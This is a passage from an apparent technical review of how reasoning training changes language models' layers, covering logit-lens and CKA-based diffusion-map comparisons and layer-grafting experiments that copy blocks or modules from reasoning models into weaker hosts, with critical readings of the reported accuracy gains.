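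Using separate tuned lenses for a base model and the reasoning model trained from it could introduce differences that come from the lenses rather than the activations. The reasoning model's lens is trained to predict that model's output, so its bias vector bₗ can raise the probability of "wait" at layer 2 regardless of the activations. Training one lens on the base model and applying it to both models avoids this, but the lens may be inaccurate on activations that only the reasoning model produces.

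### Published comparisons

Published logit-lens comparisons of a reasoning model with its own base model are scarce, and none seem to give layer-by-layer figures for a text-only pair. *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay* (Xing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it covers models that take images as well as text. They gave each base model and its RLVR-trained version the same inputs and computed the layerwise divergence with the formula above. The shifts were larger at positions where the base model's logit-lens reading was confident than at positions where it was uncertain.

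Reinforcement learning could produce both this result and the seemingly opposite one in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which found the largest differences between the models at positions where the base model's predictions were uncertain. That study compared final predictions along written solutions, whereas Xing and colleagues examined intermediate states while the models processed the problem. Xing and colleagues also rescaled the divergence within each layer, so their results can show which positions changed most at a given depth, but not which depth changed most.

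A text-only version would be simple to run. It would use solutions from a third model, read both streams through the base model's head, and leave out layers where the lens rarely agrees with the base model's final prediction. It would also need a control, because any further training changes the activations. The instruction-tuned sibling is a natural choice, because a peak that appears for the reasoning model but not for its sibling is more likely to be related to reasoning.

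### The diffusion-map method

Lee and colleagues took a less direct route, adapted from brain imaging. Neuroscientists describe a brain region by how its activity relates to that of every other region. Lee and colleagues described each part of a language model in the same way, and looked for the parts whose relationships had changed after reasoning training. The procedure has six steps:

1. Record activations at 11 sites in every layer. Six are in attention (the normalised input, the queries, keys and values, the combined output of the heads, and the output projection). Five are in the MLP (the normalised input, its two expanding projections, their product, and the compressing projection). A 32-layer model has 352 sites.
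2. Compute CKA between every pair of sites within the same model. For the 32-layer model, this gives a table of 352 × 352 scores.
3. Keep the largest 10% of scores in each row, and measure how similar the rows are to one another. Two sites come out as similar if they resemble the same other sites.
4. Convert these similarities into the probabilities of a random walk that moves more often between similar sites. The leading informative eigenvector of the walk gives each site one coordinate, and sites that the walk moves between easily get similar coordinates. This is the diffusion map.
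5. Repeat the first four steps for the other model, and align the results. Eigenvectors can come out flipped or mixed, so Lee and colleagues took the first three from each model, found the Procrustes rotation that best matched the reasoning model's to the base model's, and shifted the result so that the first layers coincided.
6. Average the coordinate over the 11 sites in each layer. The absolute difference between the two models' averages is that layer's displacement.

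To choose a span, they smoothed the displacement over three layers and took the longest unbroken run of layers where it was at least 70% of the maximum. They excluded the last layer and required the span to cover at least 15% of the layers examined. The texts were the short problem statements of MATH-87, so the method located differences in how the models processed a problem rather than how they generated a solution.

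Training barely changed the overall shape of the coordinate profiles, but each pair had a localised peak in displacement. Average displacement was 1.29 to 2.69 times as large inside the chosen span as outside it. Layers in the table are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers | Chosen span | Share of layers | Span if compared with the instruction-tuned model | Same-width span around the largest weight change |
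|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 26 | 16–24 | 35% | 1–4 | 0–8 |
| Qwen 7B | 28 | 12–18 | 25% | 4–18 | 18–24 |
| Ministral 8B | 34 | 25–31 | 21% | 0–4 | 1–7 |
| Llama 8B | 32 | 15–22 | 25% | 17–22 | 21–28 |
| Qwen 14B | 48 | 25–31 | 15% | 23–29 | 1–7 |
| Ministral 14B | 40 | 16–21 | 15% | 7–13 | 0–5 |

The spans don't share a common depth. They begin anywhere from 40% to 74% of the way up the network.

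### How stable the spans are

The selected span depends on several choices in the method, including the threshold. The 70% threshold produced a 15-layer span for Llama, so Lee and colleagues raised it to 85% for that model to limit the size of the graft. At 85%, the span for the 7B Qwen model would have moved from layers 12–18 to layers 4–7. The spans for the two 14B models look more stable, moving by at most one layer across seven thresholds, but all of them were at the minimum width.

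Using the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model as the reference moved all three Ministral spans to early layers, where none overlapped the original spans. Changing the texts had a similar effect. Spans chosen from AIME 2024 problems overlapped the MATH-87 spans in only two of the six pairs, and those chosen from AIME 2025 problems overlapped in none. If the method located a fixed site of reasoning in each model, harder mathematics problems should have led to roughly the same layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that problems within a model's ability reveal the useful changes more clearly, which is possible but untested.

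The diffusion map also affects which span is chosen. A simpler score, the distance between matching rows of the two models' CKA tables, uses the same raw data, but in three of the six pairs it led to a span that shared no layers with the diffusion-map span. The main argument for the diffusion-map spans is that grafting them raised accuracy on average and worked better than grafting spans chosen by the simpler score.

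The OLMo checkpoints show how such a peak forms. Displacement appeared at layers 12 and 13 within the first 1,000 steps of supervised reasoning training, reached layer 14 by step 2,000, and later spread to layers 8 to 11. Lee and colleagues measured how closely the pattern in layers 8 to 14 matched its final form, on a scale from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the end of training). The score was 0.41 at step 2,000 and 0.97 at step 12,000.

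Across seven checkpoints, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on MATH-87, but almost anything that grows during training will correlate with accuracy. On AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.96 for these layers and 0.92 for the best span elsewhere. After step 12,000, the pattern stayed much the same while accuracy on the two AIME tests rose by another 13 to 18 percentage points, so this measurement missed some of the improvement from training.

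### The size of the weight change

The simplest comparison needs no text at all. For each layer, one can subtract the base model's weights from the reasoning model's and divide the size of the difference by the size of the original weights:

Dₗ = ‖W_reasoning − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

Lee and colleagues computed this for all six models in the table above, once for the reasoning training and once for the instruction tuning. They ranked the layers by weight change and by displacement. The median correlation of −0.014 mentioned earlier comes from these 12 pairs of rankings. In four of the six models, the span around the largest weight change shared no layers with the displacement span.

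The size of a weight change can be a misleading measure of how much the computation changes, because the effect also depends on the inputs. Changing a matrix's weights by ΔW changes its output for an input x by ΔW · x. If every input is nonzero only in its first coordinate, training can alter every weight that multiplies the second coordinate without any effect, while a tiny change to the weights for the first coordinate affects every token. Later layers can also amplify a small change in the output or suppress a large one.

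Weight changes can even be largest in the layers that seem to matter least. In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied self-improvement, in which a model writes several solutions to each training problem and then trains on those that reach the right answer. They estimated each layer's importance by multiplying each of its weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight and summing the absolute values. This approximates how much removing the weights would change the loss.

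In a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model, the early and late layers mattered most for MATH problems and the middle layers mattered least. Self-improvement changed the middle layers most, whereas Alibaba's much longer training, which turned the general model into the mathematics model using 700 billion tokens, changed the early and late layers most. Self-improved models usually got better at problems like those they had practised on and worse at other mathematics tests. Yuan and colleagues interpret this pattern as memorisation in layers that contribute little to reasoning.

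The evidence for that interpretation is weak. In both cases, the weight change varied by only about a fifth between the least and most altered layers, so training changed the whole network fairly evenly. The importance score also measures which weights the mathematics model relies on, not where training added something. Both this weight comparison and Lee and colleagues' support the narrower point that the most heavily altered layers need not be the ones that matter for the task.

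### Similar activations, different reasoning

Models can have very similar activations and still give different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Average CKA was higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), the opposite of what we would expect if similar activations meant similar reasoning. Pairs of models that gave different answers also had more similar activations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

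Mathematics was an exception. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, CKA was 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they describe this as an explanation after the fact. The models also came from different families, which differ far more than a base model and a reasoning model trained from it, so the figures can't be applied directly to such a pair.

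Two of their other results matter more for a matched pair. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Architecture alone can therefore produce a high score, so a CKA of 0.9 between a base model and a reasoning model means little without a baseline. Similarity also depended heavily on depth. It averaged 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers.

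A classifier trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations was right 66% of the time when applied to another model, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, so the models made little use of this shared information.

Agreement in the logit lens also doesn't establish that two models' internal states are similar. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, start from an earlier proof that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map brings their final-layer states close together. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so large changes to the scores of very unlikely tokens barely affect it. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small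 divergence does limit the difference in scores if no token's probability falls below some minimum. But the limit is very loose. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it allows a squared difference of at least 70 million times the divergence.

A large, clean difference can be just as misleading. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a linear classifier learned to tell from a model's activations whether a task called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32, 80% of the way through the network. But the classifier had picked up differences in the tasks' formatting. The model reasoned the same way on all three kinds of task, and interventions on the activations showed that the separation played no functional role in its reasoning.

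## Copying blocks of layers from the reasoning model into the weaker one

Copying a block of layers from the reasoning model into the weaker one directly tests whether a difference between the two models' activations affects their answers. Lee and colleagues did this with six sets of models in 2026, and their results make up much of the evidence so far.

### The procedure

1. Choose a width and a starting layer. In a 32-layer model, these might be eight layers starting at layer 15.
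2. Overwrite every weight in those host layers with the donor's. In a Llama layer, this means four attention matrices, three MLP matrices and two sets of normalisation weights. The token table, the other layers, the final normalisation and the output head stay as they were in the host.
3. Run the hybrid on the test problems with the host's prompt and sampling settings, and with no further training.
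4. Move the block up by two layers and repeat until it reaches the top. With eight-layer blocks in a 32-layer model, this gives 12 or 13 hybrids.

Block width has to stay the same when comparing positions. A wider block brings in more of the reasoning model's training but also replaces more of the weaker model, and a block covering every layer would nearly reproduce the reasoning model. A gain at one position shows that those layers can help, but it is evidence about depth only if blocks of the same width help less at other positions.

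Before grafting, Lee and colleagues used their diffusion-map measure to choose one block of six to nine layers per model, at the depth where the base and reasoning-trained models' activations differed most. They tested 85 hybrids in all, each three times on MATH-87 and two years of the AIME, producing more than 80,000 written solutions.

### Gains and losses in six hosts

The hosts were instruction-tuned models. The table gives each one's accuracy before and after the graft, in percent, averaged over the three runs.

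| Host | Grafted layers | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 | 78.9 → 82.8 | 26.7 → 35.8 | 13.1 → 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 | 78.2 → 78.9 | 11.9 → 17.5 | 10.0 → 17.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 | 83.1 → 83.9 | 35.6 → 43.1 | 27.2 → 29.7 |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 | 41.0 → 47.9 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 0.8 → 1.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 | 74.3 → 78.2 | 14.2 → 19.4 | 13.3 → 17.2 |
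| Ministral 14B | 16–21 | 86.2 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 47.5 | 31.4 → 35.6 |

The average gains were 3.2 points on MATH-87, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, the Llama host lost 1.9 points and the 14B Ministral host lost 0.6.

The 95% intervals for the three averages are 0.8 to 5.6, 1.8 to 6.6 and 1.2 to 9.1 points. They account only for randomness in generating new solutions, not for the choice of problems or models. Intervals calculated from the gains in the table, with the six hosts as the sample, are 0.8 to 5.6, −0.5 to 8.8 and 0.9 to 9.3 points, so the AIME 2024 gain could be zero. Even these intervals may be too narrow, since three of the hosts are different sizes of one model family and the Qwen and Llama donors were all distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

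MATH-87 was used both to choose the blocks and to test them, so the other 413 problems of MATH-500 are a cleaner check. In a single run on those 413, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points (3 to 15 problems) in five of the six hosts and fell by 1.0 point in the 14B Ministral host. If grafting did nothing and each host were equally likely to go up or down, at least five of the six would still go up about one time in nine.

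The recovered share can't be used for the Ministral models here, because the 8B and 14B donors scored below their hosts and the 3B donor led by only 2.4 points. The other three donors had clear leads:

| Host | Donor's lead (points) | Gain from the graft (points) | Recovered share | Share of layers grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 9.5 | 2.0 | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen 14B | 13.3 | 2.2 | 17% | 15% |
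| Llama 8B | 35.9 | 3.7 | 10% | 25% |

The hybrids gained at most a fifth of the donor's lead. They should have gained most of it if reasoning training worked at a few depths and these blocks covered them. With Llama on AIME 2024, the donor usually solved 17 of the 27 problems that the host usually got wrong, but the graft raised accuracy on those 17 by only one percentage point.

### Whether the position matters

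Average accuracy across the six hosts rose as grafts covered more of the chosen block. Grafts that missed the block entirely made the host worse. The chosen block also beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of host and test, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only eight.

The average of the other positions is easy to beat because it includes grafts near the bottom of the network, which can lower scores sharply. Copying layers 0 to 8 into the 3B Ministral host, for example, cut its MATH-87 score from 78.9% to 66.7%. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested blocks of the same width chosen by other reasonable rules. Their chosen block beat the block around the largest weight change by 7.1 points on average, and the block around the largest change in CKA scores by 4.9. It also beat a block in the middle of the network in 13 of 15 comparisons, with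 an average lead of 6.8 points across all 15. In the 14B Ministral model, the middle block and the chosen block were the same layers.

These comparisons suggest that position matters, but they don't establish that each model has only one right position. When Lee and colleagues ran their selection procedure on Wikipedia passages instead of mathematics problems, it picked layers 26 to 35 of the 14B Ministral model, which don't overlap the original block. Grafting them gave 88.5%, 50.0% and 35.3% on the three tests, compared with 89.3%, 47.5% and 35.6% for layers 16 to 21. The two blocks did about equally well, although the comparison isn't perfectly matched because the Wikipedia block was four layers wider.

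The procedure worked poorly when it used harder mathematics problems to choose blocks. Blocks chosen with AIME 2024 problems beat the average of three random blocks on that test in three of six models, and those chosen with AIME 2025 problems did so in one.

### Problems fixed and broken

Across all hosts and tests, hybrids with the chosen block still solved 91.9% of the problems that the host had solved, compared with 82.2% for hybrids with equally wide grafts that missed the block (a difference of 9.6 points, interval 7.2 to 12.1). Hybrids with the chosen block also solved more of the problems that the host had failed, 18.1% compared with 10.0%.

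An untouched host also fails some of these problems on a second attempt, so the gap in retention between graft positions is more informative than either figure alone. The gap was widest in the Llama host, where retention was 80.1% with the chosen block and 56.1% with grafts that missed it, and narrowest in the 14B Ministral host, at 93.8% and 90.2%. In every host, the chosen graft increased the number of problems solved, and the grafts that missed the block reduced it.

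The retention figures suggest that one position could also do better than another because grafting there does less damage. A graft's net effect is the gain from the donor's training minus the loss from mismatch with the surrounding layers. Suppose two blocks each carry enough of the reasoning training to fix 12 problems, but one breaks 4 through mismatch and the other breaks 15. The scores would then be +8 and −3, and the second block would appear to hold no reasoning. A sweep of grafts therefore identifies donor layers that are both useful and compatible, and it can miss useful layers that fit badly.

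A gain might also come from removing the host's instruction tuning in the replaced layers. Grafting in the base model's version of those layers would test this, since it removes the instruction tuning without adding reasoning training.

### Longer solutions

Hybrids with the chosen block wrote longer solutions on average than hybrids grafted elsewhere, so length might explain the gain. Lee and colleagues tested this by using the word "Wait" to keep the ungrafted host writing, as described earlier. They used two target lengths for each host, one close to the hybrid's typical length and one longer. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent.

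| Host | No graft | Forced, shorter target | Forced, longer target | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 25.8 | 29.2 | 27.5 | 38.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 36.1 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 13.6 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 22.2 |
| Ministral 14B | 45.0 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The graft beat both forced conditions in four of the five hosts, and it also beat them in the same four on AIME 2025. On the easier MATH-87 problems, the shorter forced condition scored slightly higher than the graft in the 8B Ministral host (85.8% against 84.7%) and the 14B Ministral host (88.5% against 88.1%). Lee and colleagues left out the 7B Qwen host because it continued with unrelated text.

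Extra length alone therefore doesn't explain the AIME gains. But forcing only crudely imitates a reasoning model. A host that has to write "Wait" after finishing a correct solution may switch to a wrong one, which would explain why forcing lowered the 14B Qwen score. The grafted layers could still work partly by helping the host continue at the right times.

The 14B Ministral row also shows how much a single host's result can vary. In the main experiment, this graft lowered the host's AIME 2024 score by 0.6 points. Here, the same graft raised the score by 6.9 points on the same 30 problems. Lee and colleagues had moved the instruction from the system message to the user's message and sampled new solutions, and either change could explain the difference.

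### How closely the hybrid resembles its donor

If a graft transfers the donor's way of reasoning, the hybrid's predictions should move towards the donor's. Lee and colleagues had each donor write a solution to every problem, ran the donor, host and hybrid over the same tokens, and computed

closeness = 1 − Σ KL(donor, hybrid) / Σ KL(donor, host)

where the sums run over every token in the donor's solutions. A score of 0 means the hybrid is as far from the donor as the host was, and 1 means it makes the donor's predictions exactly. On MATH-87, the score was 0.70 for the 7B Qwen hybrid, 0.35 for the 14B Qwen, 0.27 for the Llama and 0.14 for the 3B Ministral. The 14B and 8B Ministral hybrids scored −0.16 and −0.39, so the graft had moved them away from their donors.

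A hybrid's accuracy evidently doesn't always rise with its resemblance to the donor. The 8B Ministral hybrid gained 7.5 points on AIME 2024 even though its predictions became less like the donor's. The 7B Qwen hybrid came closest to its donor but recovered only 21% of the donor's lead on the held-out problems.

Sorting the AIME problems by whether the donor usually solved them separates the model families in a similar way. In the three hosts with distilled donors, almost all the improvement was on problems that the donor usually solved. On AIME 2025, for instance, the 7B Qwen hybrid gained 10.6 points on 11 such problems and 1.1 points on the 15 that neither model usually solved. The Ministral hybrids also improved on problems where both host and donor usually failed. On AIME 2024, the 3B Ministral donor didn't usually solve any problem that its host missed, so the hybrid's 9-point gain can't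 have come from acquiring solutions that the donor reliably produced.

The grafts didn't transfer all the differences between donor and host. In five of the model sets, the donor scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher than the host on factual trivia questions, but the hybrids' scores differed from their hosts' by only −5.0 to +2.8 points.

### Donors at successive stages of training

The OLMo experiment used a base model as the host, so the graft removed no instruction tuning. Lee and colleagues copied seven-layer blocks from eight checkpoints of the supervised reasoning training into the base model, at 13 positions each. The entries below show how many of the 87 MATH-87 problems were solved, averaged over three runs. The ungrafted base model solved 34.7.

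| Grafted layers | Donor at step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 20,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 30.0 | 27.3 | 23.7 | 22.3 |
| 8–14 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| 14–20 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 38.3 | 43.0 |
| 22–28 | 35.0 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| 24–30 | 36.7 | 42.3 | 25.7 | 12.3 |

The activation analysis had picked out layers 8 to 14. With the donor from step 20,000, this block gave the best score of any position, but with the fully trained donor it came fourth and layers 22 to 28 came first. Over three runs with the fully trained donor, the grafted model solved 51, 41 and 42 problems with layers 22 to 28, and 45, 38 and 42 with layers 8 to 14. The average difference was three problems, and it varied too much between runs to rank the two blocks reliably. Ten of the 13 positions beat the ungrafted host on average, which fits an improvement spread over much of the network better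 than one confined to layers 8 to 14.

The effect of a graft also depended on the donor's checkpoint. The donor itself improved with more training, but the gain from grafting its layers 8 to 14 peaked at 14.6 points at step 20,000 and fell to 8.0 by the end. The effect of layers 24 to 30 changed much more, from improving the host's score at step 8,000 to cutting it to about a third of its ungrafted level by the end of training. At that endpoint, layers 22 to 28 gave the best result and layers 24 to 30 the worst, even though the two blocks share five layers. The collapse must therefore depend on bringing in layers 29 and 30 or on leaving out layers 22 and 23. The late layers may have gradually adapted to signals that only their own model's earlier layers supply, but grafting late layers alone can't confirm this.

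Copying layers 8 to 14 raised AIME scores by roughly 2 to 8 percentage points at every stage of the donor's training, with no trend across stages. The base model got 9 of 120 attempts right on one year's exam and 6 of 120 on the other, while the fully trained model got 85 and 70. Even the largest gains therefore closed no more than about 15% of the gap. This comparison is rough because the fully trained model had a limit of 30,000 tokens and the hybrids had a limit of 16,384.

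### Grafts involving a medical model

In the medical exchange described earlier, copying layers 13 to 18 into the instruction-tuned model produced a gain with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 9.2 points. The interval for the reverse exchange, −1.3 to 3.0 points, includes zero. Both intervals come from a single run, so they don't account for randomness in how the models generate answers.

Lee and colleagues also grafted layers 15 to 22 of the Llama reasoning model into the medical model. The MATH-87 score rose by 3.4 points, but the interval included zero, and medical accuracy barely changed. Grafting eight-layer blocks from the bottom of the network lowered both scores. Grafting the top eight layers sharply reduced medical accuracy and often made the model repeat itself. The late OLMo layers caused similar damage, but in the Llama experiment the donor and host had different kinds of further training.

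### Early, middle and late thirds of a vision-language model

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, asked which layers reinforcement learning improves in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1. All three start from Qwen models and apply supervised training on written solutions, then RLVR. The host was the checkpoint between the two stages and the donor was the finished model, so the grafts tested the effect of reinforcement learning on a model that had already learned to reason at length.

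Li and colleagues divided the 28 layers into an early third (0 to 9), a middle third (10 to 18) and a late third (19 to 27), and built all six possible hybrids. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly refines the middle and late layers, and that these changes are transferable and necessary. As further support, they found that attention from tokens in the written solution to the image increased after reinforcement learning in all three recipes, mostly in the middle and late layers.

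Their scores on text-only mathematics problems support this conclusion less strongly. The first row of the table shows the host's score in percent, and the other rows show changes from that score in percentage points.

| Layers from the RL-trained model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (host's score) | 78 | 60 | 81 |
| Early | −5 | +19 | +4 |
| Middle | +2 | −4 | +5 |
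| Late | −5 | +4 | +3 |
| Early and middle | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| Early and late | −5 | +12 | +7 |
| Middle and late | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| All (the donor) | 0 | +2 | +7 |

In the MMR1 recipe, copying the early layers alone gave by far the largest gain, 19 points, while copying the middle and late layers together gave 1 point. In the ReVisual-R1 recipe, the early layers did as well as the middle and late layers combined, and the early and late layers together matched the reasoning model. In the OpenMMReasoner recipe, reinforcement learning hadn't improved text reasoning, so there was no gain to trace to particular layers.

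A second score strengthens the case for the middle and late layers, but the early and middle layers do about as well. This score counts the problems that a model gets right both from the image and from a written description of the image paired with a blank picture. The middle and late layers together raised it by 4, 5 and 3 points in the three recipes, and they were the only combination to improve both scores in every recipe. The early and middle layers together raised it by 8, 4 and 2 points and never lowered either score. Averaged over the two scores and three recipes, the gain was 3.5 points for the early and middle layers and 3.3 for the middle and late layers. Both combinations include the middle third, so the results give no reason to prefer late layers over early ones.

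Most of these differences may be noise. Every score is a whole number, which suggests tests of about 100 problems, and at that size a score near 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The 19-point jump is too big to dismiss as noise. It put the hybrid 17 points above its donor, so it can't be a simple transfer of the donor's advantage. A change in answer format or response length could produce such a jump, so researchers would need to rule these out before attributing it to better reasoning.

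### Freezing layers during training

Li and colleagues tested whether the gain requires changes to the late layers by repeating the reinforcement learning in the OpenMMReasoner recipe with one third of the layers frozen. If it does, freezing the late layers should remove the gain.

| Training | Text reasoning | Image and description both right |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26 | 21 |
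| Reinforcement learning, all layers | 34 | 29 |
| Early layers frozen | 36 | 31 |
| Middle layers frozen | 38 | 29 |
| Late layers frozen | 34 | 27 |

With the late layers frozen, the model scored 34 on text reasoning, the same as with full reinforcement learning, so it kept the whole 8-point gain. It kept 6 of the 8 points gained on the second score. Li and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their claim that preventing updates to the late layers eliminates the improvements. Freezing the middle layers, which their account implies should be just as damaging, gave the highest text-reasoning score of all.

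The model with frozen late layers scored lowest of the three partly frozen models in both columns, as they predicted, but the differences are only 2 to 4 points. The results on their three image-based benchmarks are also inconclusive. On MathVision, full reinforcement learning lowered the score from 18.4 to 14.1, and the model with frozen late layers scored 16.8. On MathVerse, the model with frozen early layers did worst.

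The same host scored 78 on text reasoning in the graft experiment and 26 in this one, so the test settings also seem to have changed. The model trained on all layers appears to be the recipe's published checkpoint, while the frozen models come from new runs with small batches and responses of at most 2,048 tokens. If so, the models differed in their training setup as well as in which layers were frozen.

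Even a better-controlled freezing test wouldn't measure the same thing as a graft, because when some layers can't change, training can produce the improvement in others. If the gain remains, the frozen layers aren't necessary for it, but they may still contribute much of it in an ordinary training run. The gain can also disappear because freezing made training itself less effective. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with some layers frozen did worse than models trained in full that then had those layers reset to their original weights. Both methods leave the same layers unchanged at the end, so the difference must come from what the other layers learned.

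### Middle layers from an English reasoning specialist

Experiments on other languages test the middle layers more cleanly. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could do mathematics in languages with little mathematical training data. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English word problems and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then combined the mathematics model's middle layers with the language model's bottom and top layers, a method that dates from October 2024.

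Restoring the original weights in the first five and last two layers of a mathematics model hadn't reduced its performance, so those layers were free for the language training. With the default settings, the hybrids averaged 32.4% on school mathematics in Swahili, compared with 29.5% for the mathematics models and 24.7% for the language models. Scores in Telugu also improved, from 20.1% to 22.7%. In Bengali and Japanese, the hybrids did worse on average than the mathematics models.

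The "middle" layers here make up most of the network. The best settings took three to five layers from the bottom of the language model and at most two from the top, so 25 to 29 of the 32 layers came wholly or partly from the mathematics model. The experiment separates the outermost layers from the rest, but gives little evidence about which of the remaining layers hold the mathematical ability.

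Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, applied the method to long reasoning with a much narrower block of layers. They trained six specialists from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, on about 10 billion tokens each, to reason in French, German, Spanish, Chinese, Swahili or English. For comparison, they trained another model for each language on the same questions and answers but with the reasoning in English. Reasoning in English usually gave better results.

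They then copied layers 13 to 22 of the English specialist into each of the other five, except the Chinese one, for which they used layers 13 to 20. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming in the language named.

| Language | Host | Hybrid | Donor (English specialist) | Benchmark model reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
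| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 66.5 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 38.0 | 70.5 |

Lasbordes and colleagues report that the grafts closed all of the gap to the benchmark model in Spanish, 89% in French, 83% in German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. The benchmark model supplied no weights, so these figures don't measure how much of the donor's ability the grafts recovered. The donor was worse than the host in Chinese and Swahili because it had never trained on questions in those languages, but the hybrid beat both the donor and the host in all five languages. The donor scored only 38% in Swahili, yet its middle layers evidently helped a host that could already understand the questions.

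The French gains were mostly in mathematics and programming. Scores rose by 4.6 points on school mathematics, 3.4 on the AIME and 2.8 on code, compared with 0.1 on general knowledge. Lasbordes and colleagues had picked the block by its accuracy on these same French tests, which may overstate the French gains. They then used the same block for German, Spanish and Swahili, where it worked about as well. In a smaller French experiment with another model, SmolLM3-3B, the average rose from 53.6% to 55.0%.

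The position of the copied block affected the language of the reasoning much more sharply than its quality. The French specialist kept reasoning in French with any ten-layer block from within layers 0 to 22, but switched to English when the block extended higher. In the Chinese specialist, even copying layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the solutions switch back to English partway through, which is why that graft stopped at layer 20.

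Lasbordes and colleagues also ran a control that the mathematics experiments of Lee and colleagues lack, in which they copied the same layers from a different donor. The French specialist scored 72.4% with its own layers, and 72.1% and 72.3% with layers 13 to 22 copied from the German and Chinese specialists. All the specialists had trained on versions of the same problems, so the gain came from something particular to the English model's middle layers, not from replacing layers in general. Since the French specialist could already reason at length, the gain reflects the advantage of learning to reason in English over learning in French. That difference is much smaller than the one between a base model and a reasoning-trained model.

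## Exchanging one kind of module at every depth

A block graft keeps each layer whole and varies the depth. An experimenter can also do the reverse, and exchange one kind of module in every layer while leaving the rest alone. If reasoning training mostly changed one kind of computation, such a graft should bring much of the gain even though the change runs through the whole network. In the 32-layer Llama model, these are the main candidates:

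| Kind of module | What it does | Weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | Set which positions a head reads and what it takes from them | 805 million | 10% |
| Output projections | Turn the heads' results into additions to the residual stream | 537 million | 7% |
| MLPs | Process each position separately | 5.6 billion | 70% |
| Normalisation weights | Scale each coordinate before a module reads it | 0.27 million | 0.003% |

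The token table and output head make up the other 13%. Blocks of equal width contain equal numbers of weights, but an MLP graft replaces about ten times as many weights as an output-projection graft, so it brings in more of the reasoning training and can disrupt the host more. Module grafts also separate weights that were trained together, such as an output projection and the value projection it reads from, so the coordinates inside the heads have to match as well.

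### Output projections in a 1.5B pair

Shao and Wu proposed in May 2025 that the output projections are the main source of a model's reasoning ability. They started from the size of the weight changes caused by distillation. In the 14B and 32B Qwen models, the output projections had changed at least twice as much as any other kind of module. In the 1.5B model, they had the second-largest change.

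A large weight change does not necessarily have a large effect, so they also copied one kind of module at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested each hybrid on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The 80% recovered share calculated earlier comes from this experiment.

| Grafted into the base model | Problems solved | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2,421 |
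| Output projections | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value projections | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLPs | 0 | 15,532 |
| Everything (the donor) | 7 | 11,892 |

The gain of four problems would not normally count as evidence of an improvement, because chance could too easily produce it. An exact test on the counts of fixed and broken problems gives the probability of a chance result at least this lopsided in either direction. In the most favourable case, the graft fixed four problems and broke none, and the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. In the least favourable case, it fixed six and broke both that the host had solved, and the probability is 0.29. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing and compares 2 of 30 with 6 of 30, gives 0.25.

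The other two hybrids solved nothing, so in each comparison all six differences favour the output projections. If each difference were equally likely to favour either hybrid, the probability of all six favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. The evidence that output projections do less damage than other modules is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they improve the host. Shao and Wu ran no significance tests, and argue instead that several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

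### Normalisation mismatch at 7B

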